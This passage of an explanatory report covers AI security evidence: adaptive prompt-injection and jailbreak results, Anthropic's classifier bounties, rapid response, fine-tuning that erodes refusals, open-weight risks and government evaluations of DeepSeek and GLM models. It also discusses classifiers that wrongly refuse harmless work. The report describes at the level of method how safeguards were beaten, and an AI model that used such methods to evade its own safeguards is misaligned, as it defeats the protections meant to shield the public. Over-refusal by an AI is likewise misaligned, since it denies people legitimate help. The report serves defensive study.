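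The user's request also affected how often attacks succeeded. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, they succeeded 17% of the time when the user spelled out the whole task and 54% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. The higher figure rests on only 24 cases, but it suggests that builders can reduce the risk by defining tasks narrowly. A hiring tool that scores each CV against a fixed list of requirements gives an injection less scope to change the task than an assistant told to "deal with my inbox".

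Attacks developed on one model appear to work poorly on another. Hofer and colleagues developed attacks on small open-weight models and found that these didn't transfer to GPT-5. When they ran a search against GPT-5 directly, about 5% of attempts succeeded. An attacker who doesn't know which model a product uses, or can't get access to it, is therefore at a disadvantage.

Newer models have also become much better at resisting attacks written by people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives success rates from the public competition that CAISI described, ranging from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers held further rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues,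 2026) reports that by the autumn, attacks taken from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But testers who reuse attacks that people wrote for other models are running a static test again.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore built a stronger attacker, a group of 16 agents that shared notes and had up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. It succeeded at least once in 34% of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model tested. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash it succeeded in 90%, and against the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 99%.

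These figures don't predict how often users will be harmed, because the team switched off Google's defences outside the model and the attacker only had to trigger an unrelated, usually harmless action. A model that would refuse to leak a password might still log a stranger's blood pressure. In a smaller AgentDojo test with those defences on, a version of the attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries.

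A test result depends on how capable the attacker was. With 150 tries per scenario, groups of agents running on three weaker Gemini models failed in every scenario against Gemini 4 Argon. When Gemini 4 Argon ran the attack against itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios. A firm that had tested only with the weaker attackers would have recorded a perfect result, which the release of a more capable model would have made obsolete. So the result of an adaptive test also needs a date and a description of the attacker, and the firm needs to repeat the test when better attackers become available.

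Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 63 jailbreak defences and tested some of them on two small models. They found that the benefit varied greatly with the model and the attack, and could come with more false refusals and slower answers. They recommend measuring how much a defence adds to the protection the model already has. This measurement would have exposed the weakness of several results in the table above, where the defended and undefended systems performed similarly.

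Some designers have changed how they test. *AttriGuard* (2026) presents a defence against prompt injection and tests it with adaptive attacks based on the method of Nasr and colleagues, using 200 and then 500 tries per case. It reports a low attack success rate, but the sample was only 61 cases and the designers ran the attack themselves. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that every type of defence it examined did worse against adaptive attacks than against static ones. In a revised version of their paper, Chen and colleagues call their training method an "initial step", not a solution.

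*RAISED* (2026) describes another training method and is unusually candid about its testing. Its designers ran an adaptive attack, but in most configurations the attacking program never earned any reward. They noted that the attack may have failed to learn, so they left these runs out of their results and claimed protection only against static attacks.

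## Anthropic's classifiers, a safeguard run by the model developer

PIGuard and the other detectors that failed against adaptive attackers are add-ons that a builder can put in front of any model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs classifiers on its own service, where it can monitor traffic and change the classifiers at any time. It has also paid outsiders to break them, so the evidence about their robustness goes well beyond replayed attacks.

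Anthropic's classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), were designed to stop universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell whether the advice for each step is right, so he needs a method that works reliably from beginning to end, and one that works on a single question helps him much less.

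### From written rules to a blocked reply

Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that describe allowed and forbidden content. For example, the rules for chemical weapons forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. Without the allowed categories, a classifier tends to block harmless questions on the same subject.

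A language model without refusal training then writes questions and answers for every category, so the training examples are already labeled. Other programs translate these examples, paraphrase them, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model given descriptions of known techniques writes further attacks. Anthropic adds harmless requests from contractors to reduce false refusals. If a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real ones.

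The first version used two classifiers. One checked the user's input, and the other scored the reply as the model produced it, estimating at each token whether the complete reply would be harmful. When the score passed a threshold, the software stopped the reply. This lets users read the text as it appears, but the software can't retract what it has already shown. During one test, a software fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, which at first looked like a universal jailbreak.

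### Tests of the first version

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype in a private bounty programme. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. They estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail that an unguarded model would give, and none contained fully detailed answers to more than five.

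The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. The result therefore shows only that a very strict filter can resist skilled attackers for a long time.

For a more practical version, Anthropic used smaller classifiers, allowed more kinds of harmless content and covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the research, describes an automated evaluation with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Running the classifiers required 23.7% more computation. Some of the prompts used techniques that Anthropic had kept out of the training data, but the test was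 static because no attacker could revise a prompt after it failed.

The public challenge of February 2025 gave attackers that opportunity. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The count of people may leave out those who failed at once, because 339 is also the number who passed the first question. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four people then did, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. Anthropic did not publish separate refusal or cost figures for the challenge.

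Anthropic points out that the participants had advantages over a real attacker. An automatic grader told them when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week. But a real attacker has more than a week.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the first version of the classifiers. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless material, which hid it from the input classifier. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that checked the answer without the question. These attacks also made the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. This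 did little to reassure Cunningham and colleagues, because the next attack might do less damage to the answers.

Anthropic's remedy was an "exchange classifier", which checks the reply together with the question. It roughly halved the number of serious jailbreaks per attempt but cost 50% more to run. Anthropic reduced the cost with a two-stage system, in which a cheap classifier screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a better classifier. The cheap classifier can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to another check rather than a refusal.

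In the final version, a linear probe replaces the lightweight first classifier. The probe computes a weighted sum of numbers the model already produces as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. During training, the probe's scores are averaged over 16 tokens, which stops one odd word from triggering a refusal. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the software then combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. On about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe and the second classifier tended to miss different attacks, so the combination did better than either alone.

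Cunningham and colleagues tested each design by having people try to find universal jailbreaks. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| Design | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
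| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version of the classifiers withstood about 1,736 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computation Claude Opus 4 requires.

I would read the last row of the table with some caution. If the oldest design's rate still applied, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and luck alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the newer designs combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. Anthropic advertises an 87% reduction in false refusals, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. Compared with the oldest design in the table, the reduction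 is about a third, and the final version has a slightly higher false refusal rate than the two designs before it.

Results also depend on who does the testing. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### How long an expert needs

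The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures safeguards by how long its specialists take to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system. Jailbreaking the later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique. The institute has still found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

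Safeguards can be much easier to break for other requests and on other developers' models. Xander Davies of the institute says in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team needs about 30 minutes to jailbreak the latest models from some providers and about five hours for those from others. In data from a public attack competition, a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in its resistance to attack. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much work each company puts into its defences.

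*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold between models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that would cost less than an estimated $14,000.

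Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, also has classifiers against cyberattacks. SC Media reports the results of two bounties from the model's system card, the developer's report on its safety tests. A public bounty of about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, but two that worked on particular, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes safeguards that prevent the model from doing certain tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

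These results will not hold indefinitely. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Rapid response

If someone will eventually get through, the developer also needs to fix the weakness quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a few examples of a new attack are enough to block the whole technique. The researchers gave the defence one successful example of each of six known jailbreak techniques. A language model wrote about 1,000 variants of each technique, aimed at different harmful requests, and the researchers retrained an input classifier on these variants and on harmless prompts.

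Averaged over three guarded models, the classifier cut the success rate of the same techniques more than 240-fold, and that of altered versions it hadn't seen more than 15-fold. False refusals rose only slightly. The researchers also tried automatically written text filters, which did well on the original techniques but lost much more of their effect than the classifier did when the attacks changed. This supports the old advice against lists of banned phrases.

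But the altered attacks came from a fixed set, so nobody was revising them in response to the new classifier. The experiment also assumed that the developer would notice the successful jailbreak, which an attacker has no reason to report.

Amazon researchers found a way to make Anthropic's Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. On 12 June 2026, after learning of their report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and the model returned the next day.

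However, the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that an attacker who got slightly past the boundary would still find nothing dangerous. It calls this a "safety margin". An average refusal rate can hide how much the margin affects particular people. A chemist or a security engineer may have harmless requests blocked every day, as Vals AI's results for biology and cybersecurity questions suggest, while most customers never do.

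Anthropic now combines several ways of finding and closing gaps:

- **Bounties.** An invitation-only programme in 2025 tested the classifiers before and after the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) also began to accept reports of universal jailbreaks from people outside it. After the Fable 5 episode, the company opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws for money.
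- **Triage.** With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic is drafting a scale that rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on what the attacker gains, how many tasks the method works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. It is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.
- **Monitoring and bans.** Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks, and it can investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute mentions banning malicious users as a further safeguard. A banned user may open another account, but he can no longer spend 30 quiet hours refining one attack, as a successful bounty participant could.

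AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers still lack effective channels for reporting the jailbreaks they find. This matters for rapid response because a developer can't generate variants of an attack it has never seen.

People also disagree about what deserves a report. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

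### What is left to the builder

A builder whose product runs on a Claude model guarded by Anthropic's classifiers benefits from their protection. If a recruiter tries to get weapons advice out of a hiring tool, the classifiers can block the attempt. They also cover two of the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice.

Anthropic's cyber classifiers offer very little protection against the problems most likely to arise in a builder's own product. Anthropic lists fraud, web scraping, automated purchases and theft from cryptocurrency wallets as outside their scope, although separate classifiers block some of these. The company doesn't try to stop users from extracting its own system prompts, which it publishes anyway. A builder who puts confidential information in a system prompt can't count on the cyber classifiers to protect it.

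The list of blocked uses includes moving stolen data off its owner's devices, but that rule is meant for users who ask for help with a cyberattack. A customer-service agent could instead read an email containing an attacker's instructions and forward a list of customers to a stranger. The text would contain nothing about weapons or malware, and sending email is one of the agent's normal jobs. Similarly, a shopping agent could buy the wrong thing, or a hiring tool could give a cheating applicant top marks. A classifier for catastrophic misuse isn't designed to flag any of these, however well it performed in the bounty. The application builder has to prevent them with its own permission limits, confirmation steps and tests.

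The protection also depends on the developer running the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can simply leave the classifiers out.

### Attacker's cost and the single success

Nearly all of this evidence measures how much effort a successful attack takes. Willison objected to Anthropic's first bounty, arguing that a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would already reveal a worrying gap. The prototype failed by his standard, since nine reports contained useful answers to more than six of the ten questions at half detail.

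Sharma and colleagues' reply is that a weapon needs every step to work. In a simplified model, they gave an attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. For a process with ten steps, the chance of detailed answers throughout would be:

0.6^10 = 0.6%

I find the direction of this argument persuasive, but not the number. The number depends on the steps being independent, but a method that works on one question is more likely to work on the next. An attacker can also try again, or fill a gap from a textbook. Still, partial answers are less useful than complete ones, just as a recipe is less useful with two lines missing.

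A harder problem is that a jailbreak only has to be discovered once. The one that took a bounty participant 30 hours might take the next person a minute to copy. The 30 hours also counts only the time of the person who succeeded, while all the participants together spent 1,736 hours for that single success. A skilled attacker should expect to need something closer to 30 hours, and a novice might never succeed. If the method then appears on a public forum, neither figure is a useful estimate of how long an attack takes until the developer blocks the method. Developers therefore need to report time-to-repair together with time-to-defeat, but they publish much less about repair. The Fable 5 repair took less than three weeks, while the model was switched off for everyone and the government was waiting.

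One clear advantage of measuring robustness by the effort an attack takes is that developers can make progress on it. If a single success counts as failure, every system the UK AI Security Institute has tested fails equally, including the one that took 10 minutes to break and the one that took seven hours, and developers have no reason to build the more resistant one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) similarly argues that withdrawing models over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its tests also showed that several weaker models already on the market could find the same vulnerabilities, so this jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new.

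The conclusion would be different if a jailbreak revealed a workable route to a biological weapon that no other source provided. An attacker with money and patience could afford $14,000, and the developer couldn't take the answer back once the attacker had read it. For that kind of harm, a high cost per success delays attackers and keeps out most of the people who might try, but it doesn't make the remaining successes acceptable.

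## Open-weight and fine-tuned models

Anthropic could repair Fable 5 because it ran the service that customers used to access the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Anyone can then modify the model and run it outside the developer's app or interface, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains. The developer no longer sees the requests, so it can't filter them or ban the people who send them. It can release a corrected version, but users can keep running the old one.

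Whoever runs the copy takes over these jobs. If the builder of the hiring tool switches to a downloaded model, recruiters and applicants still reach the model only through the builder's software, so the software's filters and permission limits work as before. A criminal who downloads the same model can run it without those controls, so only what the developer did before release can still hinder him.

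In *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, Maor (2026) lists lower costs, data privacy and greater control as reasons for builders to run their own models, but warns that many organisations don't address the risks.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

A builder can damage a model's safeguards by accident. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on data with no harmful content could make it comply with harmful requests more often. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) describes the same effect in 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models. Training on maths problems, sentiment labels or code raised the attack success rate, and mixing in harmful examples raised it further.

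How much fine-tuning weakens a model's safety depends on the data. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that ordinary harmless data did only modest damage to three small models, while harmless requests that the model had at first refused did far more. A model trained to answer those requests sometimes learned to refuse less in general, and then complied with harmful requests that were not in the training data.

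Fine-tuning on harmless requests weakened a model's refusals of harmful ones only if the model couldn't satisfy the training with a narrow rule about the examples. In one experiment, a Llama model initially refused 91% of the harmless requests in one training set and 94% in another. After training on the first set, it complied with 69% of a separate list of harmful requests, compared with 5% after training on the second, where a narrow rule was enough. Each compliance rate comes from a single training run, and any reply without a refusal phrase counted as compliance, so the size of the gap matters more than the exact rates.

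The finding should worry builders in medicine or computer security, where legitimate questions often look dangerous. A firm that fine-tunes a model to stop refusing such questions makes the same change that Wang and colleagues studied. Screening the training data for harmful content won't reveal the problem, because the data contain none.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations for why refusals are fragile. One is that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of a reply and a small share of the parameters, so later training easily disturbs its effects. Another is that the original training data far outweighs the refusal training data, so the model reverts towards its earlier behaviour.

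The problem also affects audio models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on selected harmless recordings raised jailbreak success rates from single digits to as much as 87%. That is the worst case, from data chosen to show the effect, and a builder with an ordinary set of recordings should expect a smaller increase.

Hosted models have a similar weakness if the developer lets customers fine-tune them. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning easily removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, and of the open-weight DeepSeek-R1. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the developer of a hosted model can inspect the training data, test the fine-tuned model and close the customer's account.

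### The US evaluation of DeepSeek

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises a comparison of Chinese and American models that CAISI published in September 2025. CAISI ran three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks covering security, ability, cost and political bias.

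CAISI tested for hijacking by giving agents ordinary tasks and planting malicious instructions where the agents would encounter them. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login credentials.

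A ratio of 12 could describe 1.2% against 0.1% or 60% against 5%, so builders also need the absolute rates. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that, on one task, R1 tried to send two-factor login codes to the attacker in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models. Both rates give a builder reason to worry, but an agent that fails in more than a third of tests is unfit to read strangers' email unless something else limits what it can do.

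CAISI also made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. The attack was already known, yet DeepSeek's refusal training barely resisted it. The 8% is weaker evidence of safety than the 94% is of vulnerability, because the test was static and didn't adapt its attacks to each model.

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls the report a political hit piece. He also has a stake, because he makes models without refusals.

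Several of Hartford's criticisms are sound. Some benchmarks were private, so outsiders can't reproduce the results. The report found no backdoor or spyware in the weights, though readers could easily take talk of national security to mean that it had. He also distinguishes between using DeepSeek's own service, which sends prompts to China, and running the weights on one's own machine, which does not.

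Hartford complains that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but the comparison included gpt-oss. However, that is only one open American model, and NIST's announcement doesn't give its score separately. The results therefore don't show how much of the gap comes from DeepSeek's training and how much from a general difference between open and closed models. Hartford accepts the finding and attributes it to DeepSeek spending less on safety training, but that explanation doesn't help a builder judge whether an agent will leak passwords.

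### What later evaluations found

Most of CAISI's later work on Chinese models measures ability. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May (CAISI, 2026), includes no hijacking or refusal tests. It reports that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas the 2025 evaluation had found DeepSeek more expensive. The newer result suggests that CAISI is not only trying to promote American products.

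CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) again evaluates security, with a more favourable result for a Chinese model. CAISI took 31 public hijacking attacks and selected the most effective for each combination of model, attacker's goal and hiding place (an email, a calendar entry or a document). None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated attacker that developed new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted for more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test covered only one goal and one hiding place, which is a narrow basis for a ranking. Google DeepMind's attacking agents succeeded against GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in nearly every scenario.

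GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working exploits and stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did.

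CAISI tested the closed models with their developers' classifiers switched on and the open models with no added filters. This is the right comparison for a builder who plans to install GLM-5.2 without adding filters, but it doesn't show how the models' own training compares or how GLM-5.2 would perform behind good filters. All of these tests used only prompts. CAISI warns that people who host an open-weight model can get around its safeguards however robust they are, so the measured compliance is a lower bound on possible misuse.

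The consequences grow as open models become more capable. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported on a Chinese model whose developer was about to publish the weights. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and the best American models did considerably better. But Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work.

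### What the developer can do before release

The most direct protection against someone who removes a model's refusals is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering material related to biological threats out of the training data and training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, and the filtering didn't harm their unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or a search tool retrieved it.

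Filtering suits specialist knowledge that few legitimate users need. It is much less promising for cyberattacks, because a model that can find and fix flaws in software has most of the skills needed to exploit them. It also does not help against prompt injection, which usually requires none of the knowledge that filtering would remove.

Another approach is to train the model so that its safeguards survive later tampering. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues did this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) by simulating fine-tuning attacks during training, and reported that the safeguards held against many such attacks. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to the attack could defeat such safeguards. The 12 defences that failed against adaptive attackers showed the same pattern,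 but failure is more serious here because the developer can't replace a failed safeguard in copies that people already have.

Publishing test results is comparatively easy. According to CAISI, Z.ai published none on GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking or on its refusals. A builder choosing a model in June 2026 therefore had to run its own tests or wait for the government's. Useful results would cover the model as people download it, without the filters on the developer's own website, and include a test of the model after its refusals have been removed.

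### What the builder can do afterwards

A builder that hosts a model can put its own filters around it. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, November 2026) tests how much this helps. Its defence combines Spotlighting with a safety reminder. The model then rereads its own answer without the conversation that produced it, and the software replaces the answer with a refusal if the model judges it harmful.

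The team tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 300 harmful requests from HarmBench. It first tried a fixed prompt for each request, then an attacking model with up to ten attempts. It measured false refusals on 250 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary customers would see fewer refusals than the table suggests.

| Model and defence | Success with fixed prompts | Success within ten adaptive attempts | Harmless prompts refused |
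|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen, safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen, Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| Qwen, layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama, none | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama, safety reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Llama, Spotlighting | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Llama, layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

The layered defence had the lowest attack success rate on both models, although on Llama its lead over the simple reminder could be due to chance. The output check, which rereads the answer, accounted for most of its advantage over a single input defence, but most of the added false refusals came from the changes to the input. A builder might therefore be better off keeping the output check and dropping some of the other layers, a combination that Bayoumi and colleagues suggest but didn't test.

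An earlier version applied the defence only to prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Anthropic's two-stage system starts with a low-compute classifier and reduces this risk by making it oversensitive.

On Llama, the reminder and Spotlighting looked equally good against the fixed prompts, but the adaptive attacker beat Spotlighting about twice as often as it beat the reminder. A builder who relied on the fixed prompts to choose between them would have been misled. Most of the attacker's gain seems to have come from repeated attempts. In a sample of 100 requests on Qwen with the layered defence, the attacker succeeded on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it couldn't.

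Choosing a different model can improve robustness as much as adding defences. Llama with no defence withstood the adaptive attacker about as well as Qwen with a layered defence, and it refused fewer than half as many harmless prompts. The gaps CAISI measured between DeepSeek's models, GLM-5.2 and the American models also suggest that the choice of model matters. For a builder that hasn't yet chosen a model, comparing a few is probably the best use of the first week of testing.

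**Retesting after every change** is especially important when the defence relies on the model to check itself. Fine-tuning that makes the model more willing to answer harmful requests may also make it worse at recognising harmful answers, and the builder would then lose both protections. Bayoumi and colleagues recommend measuring the defence on the model the builder will deploy. Their attacks were quite specific to one model, and only 7% of those that beat a defended Qwen also worked when replayed once against Llama with the same defence.

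Such tests are affordable, since all eight adaptive runs together took about 165 hours on a single consumer graphics card. But they need many cases, because when the team repeated its attack on 100 requests, about a quarter of the individual outcomes changed even though the totals stayed the same. A builder that rechecks only ten prompts after an update could easily mistake random variation for an improvement.

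### Changes that affect one another

Fine-tuning is only one of the ways a builder alters a model's behaviour. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, a paper by Neumann and Singh for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, describes the steps between a model's provider and the finished application. Firms compress the model, give it instructions, connect it to databases and filter its inputs and outputs. Each step changes what the next one receives, so the steps can strengthen, weaken or cancel one another.

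The builder of the hiring tool first compresses the downloaded model, storing its parameters with less precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. This slightly changes the calculations behind every answer, including whether the model refuses. The builder then uses a system prompt to instruct the model to be brief and always return a score, which may conflict with its training to decline or ask questions when a document looks suspicious. Finally, the builder adds a filter that blocks replies containing certain warning words. If the model used to explain why a CV looked manipulated, the filter may now delete the explanation and leave the recruiter with only the score.

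Each of these changes could pass a test on its own. Neumann and Singh argue that tests of the bare model miss the effects of combining them, while tests of the finished product may reveal a bad result without showing its cause. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed form, apparently the one Z.ai serves to its users. It checked for damage from compression by reproducing Z.ai's scores on a science test and a maths test. That is a sensible check on ability, but a compressed model could keep its maths scores and still refuse less often. A builder should also compare refusals and resistance to hijacking before and after compression.

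### Who should answer for removed safeguards

One argument for open weights is that they make users less dependent on the developer. A hospital that runs its own model doesn't have to send patients' records to another company, and it wouldn't have lost its model overnight, as Anthropic's customers did when the company suspended Fable 5. Hartford argues that open weights also keep a few large companies from controlling the technology, and that people should answer for what they do with a model as they would for what they do with a knife.

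Openness also helps defenders. Neumann and Singh note that auditors of an open model can examine its weights and the probabilities behind its answers, although the software a builder puts around it may stay hidden. Much of the evidence about fine-tuning and layered defences exists because researchers could download models and attack them without needing permission.

By contrast, CSIS, a US think tank, argues in *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* that the model's weak guardrails and open design together let criminals do things that Western models still largely prevent. It cites the security firm Check Point, which found criminal networks using DeepSeek to write malware that steals login details. The victims of that malware didn't choose the model, and they can rarely sue the anonymous criminals who used it.

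Every developer that publishes weights knows that some people will remove the model's refusals. The developer alone decides what goes into the training data and whether to release the model. Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish. The release decision is therefore the last point at which anyone can prevent the harm.

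The knife comparison is reasonable for a model that writes convincing spam, since criminals have plenty of other ways to get spam. It fails for a model that would give a novice real help with a biological weapon, because no society lets such things be sold freely and holds only the buyer responsible for the result. But making developers liable for every misuse would be too harsh, because the person who removes the safeguards acts deliberately and because free research would suffer, as AlgorithmWatch warned about the EU ban.

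A fairer rule would judge the developer on the decision to release. The developer should test the model with its refusals removed, compare the result with what people can get elsewhere, and hold back or filter a model that adds serious danger. The comparison should also account for timing. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities as similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier, so "available elsewhere" may mean available behind another company's classifiers. EU law leaves much of this open, in recital 12 on intimate images and in its rules on who becomes the provider of a modified model.

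Responsibility for prompt injection should be divided differently, because the attacker doesn't have to remove any safeguards from the model. When an agent built on an unaltered model follows instructions in a stranger's email, the developer can't blame a downloader for tampering, and the builder shares responsibility because it had some control over what the agent was allowed to do.

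## The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2025, the firm Aim Security disclosed that a stranger's email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's internal data. Copilot is the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and other Office programs, and it answers questions by searching the emails, files and chats that an employee can open. It ran mainly on OpenAI's models at the time, so OpenAI was the model developer and Microsoft was the application builder. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

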